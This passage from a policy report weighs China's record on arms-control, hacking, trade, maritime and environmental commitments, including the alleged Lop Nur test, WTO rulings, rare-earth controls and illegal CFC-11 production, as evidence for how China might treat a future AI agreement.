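NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the 9:18 signal independently. Explosions push outwards in all directions and tend to produce strong compressional waves, whereas earthquakes come from slipping rock and produce more shear waves. The signal looked more like an explosion on this measure. But NORSAR had good data from only one station, and earthquakes can produce the same pattern. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that NORSAR "can't really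 confirm or deny" a nuclear test.

Even if the event was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Kitov searched three days of the monitoring system's data for signals resembling those of known events nearby. This method can find much weaker events than routine processing, which misses many in this region below about magnitude 4. He found 30 events in an area several hundred kilometres across, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggested to Kitov that most came from mining and other industry. The alleged test falls in the same part of the day. Yeaw answered that the alleged test's signal pointed to a single shot, while mines usually fire a series of charges. No analyst has reviewed Kitov's automatic detections, so they mainly show that the standard catalogue leaves out many events in the region.

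Satellite images are inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but they add that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace.

American officials have wrongly suspected a nuclear test before. In August 1997 they suspected Russia of conducting one at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists soon placed the event under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and the CIA eventually accepted that it had not been a nuclear test. But American officials were right about Soviet biological weapons, and they may have intelligence on Lop Nur that they cannot publish.

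The timing of the accusation is odd. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* observed that the State Department made no such charge in April 2025, nearly five years after the event. American scientists set off conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 to learn what hidden low-yield tests look like, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the results may have let them reinterpret old data. A less innocent explanation is that a Chinese test would help to justify resuming U.S. nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others, as Trump had announced in October 2025.

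China may have conducted a small nuclear test, but the public evidence does not prove it. That possibility should only slightly raise estimates of China's willingness to cheat.

#### China's reply and the missing inspections

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. But China has done little to make its denial easy to check. Yeaw said that in earlier talks China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, writes that the State Department's 2020 report also described China as blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors. An innocent government might refuse access to protect other secrets, so these refusals too are weak evidence of guilt.

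The treaty lets members resolve such disputes by requesting an on-site inspection, in which a team could look for radioactive gas and signs of digging. But as Floyd pointed out, nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force. China and the United States are both among the nine countries holding that up, so both are helping to keep the dispute from being resolved.

American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that private talks with China had covered the alleged test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclarization* (2026). In October CNN reported that the Trump administration had discussed mutual visits to test sites, and that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that offer. That same week Yeaw repeated the accusation at a UN event. In advertising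 the event, the American mission had called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

On 30 September American scientists set off chemical explosives underground to improve their ability to recognise small nuclear blasts, The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). At known test sites, recordings of past explosions can already help analysts find new ones far below 500 tons. Liang cites two experts at an American weapons laboratory who put the possible limit at a few tons.

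China could benefit from small tests. It stopped testing after 45 nuclear tests, while the United States carried out more than 1,000, so Chinese designers have much less data. According to the National Academies study, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that China may have wanted to learn how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or that a permitted safety experiment may have produced a nuclear yield by accident, as some American ones did in the 1950s.

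### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, such as Chinese hackers' theft of personnel files on more than 20 million people from the US government, which US officials had discovered a few months earlier.

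This was a deep commitment because it required Chinese military units to stop stealing from foreign companies, which they had done on a large scale for a decade. The pledge provided for regular talks between ministers but no inspections. Security companies that protect corporate networks did most of the public monitoring.

The American company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the theft never stopped entirely. Another American company, CrowdStrike, saw Chinese hackers attack technology and drug companies within days of the summit.

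It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the pledge. According to FireEye, the fall began in mid-2014, over a year before the two presidents met. In May of that year, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to earn money on the side by stealing for companies. In the weeks before the summit, the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions. The pledge may have been a result of that pressure rather than a separate cause of restraint.

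Part of the recorded fall may also reflect break-ins that FireEye missed. Much of the work passed from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were fewer and more careful. If their greater care halved the share of break-ins that FireEye noticed, a 90% drop in its count would mean a drop of 80% in actual break-ins, which is still large.

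China's restraint under the agreement didn't last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still breaking into American companies' networks to steal trade secrets. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month American prosecutors charged two members of a group known as APT10, which had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach dozens of their clients. The indictment linked the two men to the Tianjin office of China's Ministry of State Security, and some of the intrusions took place after the agreement. Britain and other allies publicly supported the accusation. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

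The American evidence is considerably better here than on nuclear testing. The indictments name people, employers, victims and methods, and several governments and private companies reached similar conclusions. The evidence is weakest on the purpose of the theft, because the pledge covers only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage, and stolen aircraft designs can serve an air force as well as a manufacturer. Still, the range of civilian industries the hackers attacked makes a purely military purpose implausible. By 2018 the United States had begun a trade war with China, which gave Beijing less reason to protect the relationship, but the pledge made no exception for bad relations.

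### Agreements China has declined to join

China has for years refused to join the United States and Russia in negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, saying that the two countries with the largest arsenals must reduce theirs first. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, nearly twice the 320 or so that the Federation of American Scientists gave in 2020. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. American officials reply that China's arsenal is growing fast and that it could have enough material for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

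This refusal doesn't violate any ceiling, but the NPT obliges all its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Most non-nuclear states accuse all five nuclear powers of neglecting this obligation. Chinese officials did discuss nuclear risks with their American counterparts in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Officials of the five powers met again in New York in October 2026.

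China has become more reluctant to endorse texts on military AI as they have become more specific. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first international summit on the subject, in The Hague in 2023. The next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed but still non-binding "blueprint for action". About 60 countries, including the United States, supported it, but China did not. Neither China nor the United States joined the 2026 declaration. According to Geopolitechs' summary, Jin Liang explained China's decision by saying that the principles were vague and did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had moved first.

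China's refusals to sign non-binding declarations suggest that it gives some weight to what a text would require of it, even when nobody could enforce it. A government that signs freely and cheats later would have little reason to refuse. China may therefore be at least as likely to reject the more demanding AI proposals, such as a cap on compute, as to sign them and cheat.

### The five questions applied

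The commitments differ most in how visible a breach would be and in who would carry it out.

| Commitment | Depth | Could others see a breach? | Gain from a breach | Who acted | After discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help to uninspected nuclear plants (1992) | Moderate | Sometimes, through intelligence | A stronger partner against India | A state-owned company | New promise in 1996 |
| Missile export pledges (1992–2000) | Moderate to deep | Often, through intelligence | Sales, influence, leverage over Taiwan | State companies, later also private traders | New promises, then smaller exports |
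| Chemical weapons ban (1997) | Probably shallow | Yes at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | Small | No breach shown | – |
| Biological weapons ban (1984) | Deep if a programme existed | Hardly | Possibly large | Military institutes, if anyone | Denial |
| No large nuclear tests (1996) | Deep | Yes | Large | No breach detected | – |
| No small nuclear tests (1996) | Deep | Rarely | Moderate | Central government, if anyone | Denial |
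| No commercial hacking (2015) | Deep | Partly | Large | Intelligence service and its contractors | Denial |

China probably broke three of the seven commitments. Two cases remain unresolved, and nobody has shown a breach in the other two. These figures can't be used to estimate how likely China is to break the next agreement, since several of the cases are well known only because they led to disputes.

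China's halt to large nuclear tests is the strongest evidence in its favour. China gave up something of real military value when it had far less test data than its rivals, and it has kept to this for 30 years while building many new weapons. Other governments would have detected a large explosion within hours. The case shows that China can keep a security commitment that puts it at a disadvantage when a breach would be obvious. It is much weaker evidence about how China would treat a ban on secret training runs, which produce no shock wave for other governments to detect.

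China's record on its missile and hacking pledges counts most against it. Both pledges required it to give up something valuable, and it could deny responsibility for violations because companies or contractors did much of the selling and hacking. The Tianjin connection makes the hacking harder to deny, because an intelligence office answers to the central government in a way that a private missile trader does not. A proven nuclear test would be more damaging, because no company or local official could have carried one out without the leadership's approval.

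China has not publicly admitted a deliberate breach in any of these cases. It made the missile pledges of 1992, 1994 and 2000, the nuclear export pledge of 1996 and the hacking pledge of 2015 when the United States had imposed sanctions or was considering them. Its behaviour usually improved afterwards, at least for a while. Once the United States lifted the missile sanctions, it lost much of its leverage, and Chinese exporters resumed sales.

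## China's record on trade rules and international rulings

No international court has ruled on the charges against China over missiles, hacking or nuclear tests, so outsiders must weigh the accusers' claims against China's account. In trade, independent panels have ruled against China at least a dozen times, and how China responded is on the public record.

### What China accepted in 2001

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiation. Any WTO member can file a complaint against another, and the accused government cannot block it. A panel, usually of three trade specialists, hears the case. Its ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it, including the winner. Until the end of 2019, a working Appellate Body could hear appeals from either side. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission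 to raise tariffs in proportion to the harm.

China has accepted nothing comparable in other fields. According to the European Parliament's *China's compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021), China has often used reservations to exclude international arbitration from treaties it joins. The briefing treats trade as a notable exception, because arbitration is so central to the WTO that members can't avoid it. China wanted secure access to export markets and had to accept arbitration to get it.

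The entry terms were also unusually strict. Zhou's *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* describes several obligations that most members do not have. China gave up nearly all taxes on exports, which WTO rules generally allow, and it cannot defend such a tax on the grounds that the tax conserves a scarce resource. It promised to let market forces set prices, to have state-owned companies trade on commercial grounds, and not to make foreign investors hand over technology in return for approval. For 15 years, other members could use a special method to calculate anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on imports sold too cheaply) on Chinese goods. Few of China's other agreements required it to change so much at home.

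### How China responded to rulings

By October 2021 other members of the World Trade Organization had brought 47 complaints against China. Several governments sometimes complain about the same policy, so these covered 34 separate matters, of which 27 were complete. China settled 15 and carried out rulings in the other 12. Zhou, a law professor in Sydney, counts only one major failure among them, over the right to import films.

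That failure came from a case the United States won in 2009 against China's state monopoly on importing books, recordings and films. China opened most of the trade but kept its controls on who could import films. As compensation, it agreed in 2012 to let more American films into its cinemas.

A count of 26 successes in 27 is too generous, though. Two of the settlements were diplomatic deals that left no detailed public record of what China changed. Seven other cases concerned anti-dumping and similar duties, where China complies slowly. When China loses such a case, its Commerce Ministry usually opens a new investigation, and the duty stays in force while it runs. For example, China kept duties on American chicken from 2010 until 2018, although a panel ruled against them in 2013.

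Zhou still finds China's record in the remaining 20 cases better than those of the other large traders. Lester and two colleagues at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reached a similar view in *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (2019). Econlib's *How Much Do the Chinese Fail to Comply with WTO* quotes Lester as saying that the contrast with American and European behaviour makes this even clearer. The United States and the European Union are also the most frequent targets of follow-up complaints about non-compliance and of requests to retaliate. But they have faced far more cases, 156 and 89 against China's 47, which explains some of the difference.

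The significance of these successes is more disputed. In *Paper Compliance*, Webster (2013) accepts that China has a strong record of carrying out rulings and has reformed its laws to suit the WTO, but argues that changing a law does not guarantee a change in practice.

In a dispute over bank cards, China changed its regulations years before any American company could benefit. In 2012 a panel ruled that China had illegally reserved part of its card-payment business for UnionPay, a state-backed company. China rewrote its regulations, and Zhou lists the ruling as implemented. But American Express did not get a licence to process domestic payments until 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture did not get one until 2023. By then Chinese consumers had largely moved to paying by phone.

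Other rulings affected trade faster. In 2019 a panel found that China was mismanaging its import quotas for grain. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, writes that China's corn and wheat imports rose once it began to comply. In 2020 and 2021, its average corn imports from countries other than the United States were about 350% higher than in 2017, and its wheat imports from those countries were about 200% higher. The ruling does not explain the whole increase, because Chinese farmers also needed more feed as they rebuilt pig herds after an epidemic.

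### Rare earths, from complaint to outcome

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and weapons. Around 2010 China mined more than 90% of the world's supply. It taxed exports and limited them with annual quotas, which kept the metals cheaper for factories in China. The United States, the European Union and Japan filed complaints in March 2012.

China argued that it was protecting the environment and a resource that would run out. The WTO panel rejected this defence in March 2014. It found that the export taxes broke the terms on which China had joined the WTO, and that those terms allowed no environmental defence. WTO rules do allow quotas that conserve a resource, but the panel found that China's quotas served industrial policy. China lost its appeal in August. It dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the taxes that May, just over three years after the complaints.

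Zhou thinks the ruling was unreasonably rigid and gives China credit for obeying it on a matter of strategic importance. China deserves only modest credit, because by then it had little to lose by complying. High prices had led foreign buyers to use less and to reopen mines elsewhere, and Chinese exporters had left part of the quota unused for several years. Zhou also notes that ending the restrictions fitted China's own plans for reforming the industry.

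The three-year wait also matters because WTO rulings apply only to the future, so a government pays nothing for the period when it broke the rules. In an earlier case, China taxed imported car parts illegally for about three and a half years after the first complaint, and by the time it stopped, its car industry was the second largest in the world by volume.

A ruling also covers only the measures in that case. In 2016, a year after China complied with the rare earths ruling, the United States and the European Union had to bring new complaints about export restrictions on other raw materials. China soon removed those as well. Zhou stresses that any member can use these gaps and that the United States and the European Union have used them even more, for instance when the United States spent years defending an illegal method for calculating anti-dumping duties. This makes China's behaviour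 ordinary for a large trading power, but three years would be too long for a partner in an AI agreement to wait for a violation to end.

### Breaking a rule and defeating its purpose

The American government takes a much more negative view of China's WTO membership. Its trade office, the USTR, reports to Congress on it every year. The latest edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), published in March 2026, presents China's non-market economy and anticompetitive behaviour as the main problems. Its detailed complaints range from industrial subsidies and technology transfer to export restraints. It still lists electronic payments and cinema films, long after China lost the cases on both.

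An earlier edition called China's compliance record "poor". But according to *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the edition also attributed the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economic model rather than its "periodic non-compliance" with WTO rules. This admission deserves considerable weight because the office had every reason to accuse China of breaking rules wherever it could.

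A state can obey the text of a rule and still defeat its purpose by causing the same harm in a way the text permits or does not mention. For example, after China removed its illegal charges on foreign car parts, it heavily subsidised electric cars. WTO law restricts some subsidies, but a ruling about charges on parts could not stop a new programme with the same goal of building up Chinese carmakers.

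Secret breaches are a separate problem. In 2020 Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned importers to stop buying Australian coal, without issuing a written order. Such an instruction could well be illegal, but a complainant would struggle to prove that it existed. WTO cases are therefore much better evidence about governments' published policies than about unwritten instructions to state-owned companies.

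Governments also disagree about what China's entry to the WTO was meant to achieve. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said in a statement (USTR 2025) that China's economic model "runs counter to the norms and principles" of the WTO. Many American officials believed that China had agreed to become a market economy. Zhou argues that the entry terms contain no such commitment, although the promises about prices and state companies come close. At the time of writing, no member had brought a case based on those promises. If the rules can't constrain China's economic model, that is partly because no member had tried to enforce the broadest ones.

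China also has a complaint of this kind, against the United States and the European Union. It understood that the special anti-dumping method would end in December 2016, but both kept using it, arguing that the expiry clause only required them to do more to justify it. Zhou's study of the negotiating record supports China's reading. China brought a case against each, but dropped the US case early and suspended the EU case before any ruling was issued.

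An AI agreement could have the same problem. For example, if it capped the size of each training run, a developer could split the work into several smaller runs. This would comply with the rule, but the other side would still feel cheated.

### The Phase One purchase deal

After two years of rising tariffs, the first Trump administration turned to numerical targets. Under the "Phase One" agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate, for a total target of $502.4 billion.

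Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, found that China bought $288.8 billion:

share of the target met = $288.8 billion ÷ $502.4 billion = 57%

At the 2017 rate, China would have bought $302.4 billion over two years. It bought $13.6 billion less than that, and so none of the extra $200 billion. It reached 83% of the target for farm goods, 59% for manufactured goods, 52% for services and 37% for energy.

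The pandemic is a good excuse for part of the shortfall. Travel made up more than half of American services exports to China before 2019, and it fell by 90% in 2020. The pandemic is a weaker excuse for goods, because China's total imports were flat in 2020 and its goods imports rose by 31% in 2021. Its purchases from the United States still stayed far below the target.

Some targets were never realistic. According to Bown, the American energy industry warned the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to supply what China had promised to buy. Boeing's best-selling aircraft was grounded after two crashes. The United States and China also kept many tariffs in place, which discouraged private Chinese companies from buying. Bown thinks both sides showed some bad faith in signing such a deal.

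China did better on some of its other promises. Bown thought several were worth keeping, including those to remove technical barriers to American farm exports, respect intellectual property and open up financial services. But the USTR said in its 2022 report that the deal had failed to address its main concerns about Chinese industrial policy (Taipei Times, 2022).

The enforcement clause looked strong on paper, but it left the two sides to settle disputes without a judge. A complaint would pass from junior officials to deputy ministers and then to the two chief negotiators. If they could not settle it, the complaining side could impose a penalty that it considered proportionate. The other side could not retaliate against a penalty imposed in good faith. If it thought the penalty was in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement with 60 days' notice. The two sides also had to consult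 if a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event delayed compliance.

Washington never imposed a penalty under this clause, although China was behind from the start and had reached only 54% of its pro-rated target by June 2020. The Trump administration was promoting the farm sales before an election, and the Biden administration raised the shortfall in talks without acting on it. Most of the American tariffs were still in force, so a threat to add more had less effect. The second Trump administration opened an investigation into the broken promises in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended and shortly before the two presidents were due to meet.

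China clearly missed a commitment under the Phase One trade agreement, but the case is a poor test of whether China cheats. Both governments could see the shortfall in monthly trade figures, so China had nothing to gain by hiding it. The case is better evidence about enforcement, because the United States knew about the violation and had a legal right to respond but took no action under the agreement for years.

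### The truce of October 2025

Trump and Xi met near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, when their countries were close to a much worse trade war. Each side agreed to suspend its newest restrictions for a year, as Caixin's *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025) reported. The United States would stop enforcing a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China would suspend sweeping new controls on rare earths. According to Global Trade Alert, a group that tracks trade policy, the truce also covered tariffs, port fees, semiconductor exports and farm purchases.

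The dispute since then has been mainly about rare earths, and the two sides disagree about what China promised. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of the metals, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, and in October it announced much broader controls. The White House said after Busan that China would issue general licences for American users, which would in practice remove the April controls too. China's public account covered only the October measures. So if China is slow to issue licences under the April rules, it is breaking the central promise of the deal as the White House described it, but not the deal as China described it.

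Trade figures show that China's supply of rare earths to the United States has not recovered. China sent the United States 56 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals between May 2025 and February 2026, down from 792 tonnes in the same period a year earlier, according to Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group. Most of that period came before the Busan truce, so the figure overstates China's failure to comply. A later analysis by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS avoids this problem. They found that American rare earth imports were still nearly 75% below their earlier level a year after the truce, as reported in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026).

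Exports of finished magnets have fallen much less. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) put shipments to the United States in the first part of 2026 at 20% below their 2022–2024 average. China is therefore still selling American manufacturers most of the magnets they used to buy, while restricting the raw materials that would help them make their own.

The differences between countries suggest a deliberate policy. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that European imports have rebounded and American ones have not. If Chinese officials were just slow to process forms, buyers everywhere would have suffered about equally. Baskaran and Martin found that the controls hit the United States and Japan hardest, and China had restricted exports to Japan in January 2026.

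China has kept other parts of the bargain. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in November 2026 that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that Bessent had said the same in September, but that he also said China was falling short on its pledge to buy other farm products. China made that pledge, worth $17 billion a year, in May 2026.

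Washington's conduct is also in dispute. In a call on 6 November, American officials urged China to honour its commitments immediately, and China expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Greer said the United States was complying and its latest chip controls merely closed loopholes. But he also said neither side had finished a separate round of tariff cuts, and the United States was about halfway through its share.

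The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Greer said that the two governments had originally agreed on six-month extensions but cut this one to two months because of American doubts about compliance. A longer extension would depend largely on the volume and pace of rare earth shipments. The threat of withholding it has not yet restored supply, although Greer said that Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American licence requests.

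### The South China Sea award

China's most famous refusal to obey a ruling concerns the South China Sea, most of which it claims with a line of dashes on its maps. In January 2013 the Philippines brought a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined and which makes arbitration compulsory for many disputes. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources inside the line. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration, and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef, which lies in waters where the Philippines has exclusive economic rights.

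China had refused to take part, and it declared the award "null and void". It argues that it never consented to arbitrate this dispute. It says the dispute was really about who owns the islands and reefs, which the convention doesn't cover. Even if the case did concern the law of the sea, China says, it was about maritime boundaries, and in 2006 China had used its right under the convention to exclude boundary disputes from arbitration. It also says the two countries had agreed to settle their differences by negotiation.

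The tribunal considered these arguments in 2015, using a paper China had published, and rejected most of them. It said it could decide what rights a reef creates without deciding who owns the reef or drawing a boundary. Some scholars find this separation artificial. But under the convention, a tribunal decides disputes over its own jurisdiction, and its award is final even if one side stays away. China accepted those clauses when it ratified the convention in 1996, so its refusal to comply is a breach.

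China let Filipino fishermen return to the disputed Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, after a friendlier president took office in Manila. It presented this as a goodwill gesture, and its coast guard later began driving them away again. China still has its bases on the artificial islands. No country has imposed a serious penalty on China for ignoring the award, and the convention has no equivalent of the retaliatory tariffs that the WTO can authorise. The United States also faced no serious penalty for ignoring the Nicaragua judgment.

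### The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

China and Britain signed the Joint Declaration in 1984 to arrange Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. In it, China set out policies that would "remain unchanged for 50 years", under which Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy, independent courts, and freedom of speech, the press and assembly. Both governments registered the declaration with the United Nations as a treaty. It created no court or arbitrator to settle disputes.

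In June 2020, after a year of mass protests, China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, bypassing the city's own legislature. Police used it to arrest opposition politicians and newspaper editors. In March 2021 Beijing rewrote the election rules so that only candidates it considered patriots could stand. Britain called the security law a clear and serious breach, and after the election changes it declared China in a state of "ongoing non-compliance".

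A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said in 2017 that the Sino-British Joint Declaration was a "historical document" with no practical significance. China usually puts its case more carefully. It says that the treaty's purpose was the handover, which both sides completed in 1997, and that its policies towards Hong Kong were its own statement rather than a promise to Britain, so Britain has no right to supervise them. China also says that it still follows those policies and that national security is a matter for any central government.

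The argument about promises is hard to defend, because both governments agreed in the text to implement its declarations and made the whole document binding. The claim that security falls to the central government is stronger, because the declaration reserved defence and foreign affairs for Beijing. But that can't justify jailing people for political speech that the treaty protects. China kept much of the agreement for about two decades and broke it when the leadership came to see the city's freedoms as a threat to its rule.

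### Why China obeyed some rulings and rejected others

China explains its record by whether it had consented to be judged. It agreed to the WTO's judges, rejected the South China Sea tribunal and never accepted any judge over Hong Kong. Consent explains part of the pattern, but China kept its film controls even after the WTO ruled against them. It preferred to offer compensation when a ruling threatened the state's control over what people could watch.

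China's record fits better with how much it stood to lose by complying. The illegal taxes and quotas it abandoned were often ones it could do without, and Zhou suggests that Beijing used some rulings as outside pressure for reforms it already wanted. The European Parliament briefing found that accusations of breach tend to concern national security and territory. In human rights and climate agreements, China is typically careful to promise so little that it does not formally break them. Williams (2020), in the Brookings paper *International Law with Chinese Characteristics*, argues that China, like other powerful nations, may refuse to comply when that suits its interests, but that international law still matters to it as a source of legitimacy.

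Rare earths are the most useful comparison because both cases involve the same product. In 2015 China gave up export limits that had lost most of their value. By 2025 its control over exports had become its best leverage against American tariffs, and it kept much of that control under a truce that was supposed to relax it. China acted differently because the restrictions had become far more valuable to it, not because it had become more or less law-abiding in general.

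The cases also differ in the scope for retaliation. A country that wins at the WTO can raise tariffs with the organisation's approval, and China exports more than any other country. The Philippines and Britain had no comparable way to penalise China. But this reason to obey is weakening. In 2021, after losing a case it had brought against American tariffs on solar panels, China did as the United States had done and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. Zhou warns that China will have less and less reason to comply if the system stays broken.

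The cases are few and the factors tend to occur together, so nobody can say exactly how much each one matters. China accepts outside rulings mostly where it has less to lose and where others can retaliate. Beijing might see rules on testing AI products for sale as ordinary trade regulation, in which case its WTO record would be a fair guide. It would more likely treat a cap on compute or a pause in training as a matter of national security. If an outside panel found China in breach of such a limit, China would probably reject the ruling, as it rejected the 2016 tribunal's. This affects who should judge disputes under an AI agreement.

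## Whether Beijing can make companies and local governments comply

China's central government made the decisions to reject the South China Sea award and to override Hong Kong's autonomy. An AI agreement would also depend on people who had no say in signing it, such as company engineers, data-centre owners and provincial officials. China could therefore break the agreement without its leaders wanting to. But leaders who did want to break it could claim they had lost control.

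### The return of a banned chemical

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to expand insulating foam. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing CFC-11, and a fund paid for by rich countries helped their factories switch. China joined in 1991, received more from the fund than any other country, and reported that it had met the deadline.

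CFC-11 should then have disappeared from the air faster and faster as old foam and refrigerators leaked less of it. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 25%, or 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), to about 67,000 tonnes. Changes in air circulation could explain up to half of the apparent rise. CFC-11 had also begun to arrive at an observatory in Hawaii with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. Old foam was unlikely to be leaking that fast, so somebody was probably making the chemical again.

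A year later Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China. They combined frequent air measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island with models of how the wind carries pollution. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, and this increase made up at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The researchers found no other source, but much of the world has no monitoring station close enough to detect one.

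The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in London and Washington, had meanwhile looked for the users by talking to traders and executives and buying chemical samples online. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. Traders told EIA that most of China's foam industry used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. The treaty may have made CFC-11 even more attractive. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), EIA suspected that the price of the legal substitute had risen because China was starting to phase that out too, just as new building standards came in.

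In its first public response, at a meeting of the treaty's members in July 2018, China's delegation denounced "baseless accusations" and said that inspectors had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine of 19 companies that EIA had named. But the authorities were already acting on the tip, and that same month they demolished two hidden CFC-11 plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province. By November China was telling the other members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

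China described its crackdown in a submission that UNEP circulated as *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in the autumn of 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. They found a third hidden plant in May 2019 and inspected another 656 companies that summer. The environment ministry also sent supervisors to all 16 factories whose by-products include carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court jailed the head of an insulation company for ten months, China Daily reported. The company had used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*.

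Emissions fell quickly, and they did so before the pandemic closed factories. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the global total dropped by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in a single year, returning to roughly its level before the rise. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017.

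The crackdown probably caused much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some of the evidence is hard to square with that explanation. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China began to fall one or two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018. Inspectors also never found most of the illegal production. The two Henan plants held a total of 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11. The treaty's technical experts put illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, according to Cooling Post, so the seizures amounted to less than half a day's output. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019) reported that in May 2019, days after Rigby and colleagues published their findings, a centre at the environment ministry still called significant use of CFC-11 in China "impossible". Most producers may have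 shut down before inspectors reached them, or officials may have found more than they reported.

Yang blames weak capacity, which is the most likely explanation. Regulators watched the 50 or so licensed chemical producers closely. But foam makers are small and numerous, the CFC-11 came ready-mixed in another liquid, and inspectors had no equipment to detect it. Nobody has shown that Beijing knew, and it had little reason to approve, because the savings went to foam companies while China risked its reputation and possibly some of its funding. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reported that the other members had made financial penalties possible. They imposed none and never formally held China responsible.

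Still, the violation went on for about five years. China has one of the most watchful governments in the world, but it had not been monitoring for this kind of violation. Other countries discovered it, and only because they could sample the air without China's permission.

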